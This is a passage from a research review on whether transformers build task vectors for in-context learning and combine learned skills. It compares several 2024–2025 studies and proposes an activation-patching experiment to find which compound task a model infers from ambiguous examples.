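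Mittal, Elmoznino and colleagues (2024) tried a similar idea in *Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?*, with a different result. They also forced all information about the examples through one small vector, a task vector by design, which the rest of the model used to answer the query. In most cases they could decode the true task from the vector, and changing it changed the predictions as it should. But across a range of regression, classification and reasoning tasks, this bottleneck did not generally improve performance outside the training distribution. When they replaced the learned part that used the vector with the true formula for applying the task, performance improved greatly on most of the tasks where they tried it.

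The two results conflict less than they first appear to. The second network in Kobayashi and colleagues' model has the same form as the process that generated the data, while Mittal and colleagues used a general-purpose network. Kobayashi and colleagues' model may therefore have succeeded more because its second stage had the right form than because the stages were separate. The tests also differ. On the three tasks where Mittal and colleagues held out new combinations, including a visual puzzle and one about gene activity, the ordinary transformer already did fairly well, so the bottleneck had little room to improve on it. The clearest failures in their tests came from regression queries far outside the training range, which involve extrapolation more than composition.

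Other changes to training and design can help models combine skills without a task vector. *Towards Understanding the Relationship between In-context Learning and Compositional Generalization* (2024) reports that models composed better when their training forced them to learn in context, and that more training problems of this kind helped further. In *In-Context Compositional Learning via Sparse Coding Transformer*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) changed attention so that most weights are exactly zero and the model can copy the pattern of weights from the examples to the query. On symbolic puzzles with a quarter of the rule combinations held out, a four-layer version scored 76.3%, compared with 58.1% for an ordinary transformer and 73.2% for an earlier modified design. Chen and colleagues tested only small models. Their design represents the rule as a pattern of attention weights, so the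 rule can't be patched into another prompt as a single hidden state.

None of these studies extracts a task vector from examples that leave a compound task ambiguous, so the connection is inferred from separate findings. Wang and colleagues studied ambiguous examples of simple tasks, and Shi and colleagues added vectors for subtasks that were each clear on their own.

The prompts of Liu and colleagues could be used to test directly which task the model infers. A researcher could add simple examples to the prompt in steps, save the hidden state just before the answer to a dummy query at each step, and patch it into a prompt that contains only `* Rich Humble #`. The first word of the answer would indicate the task, since doing both operations gives "Proud", taking only the opposites gives "Poor", and only swapping gives "Humble". If the patched answer changed to "Poor" as examples of opposites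 were added, the model would be inferring the wrong task. If it stayed "Proud" while the full prompt gave "Poor", the model would have inferred the compound task but failed to carry it out.
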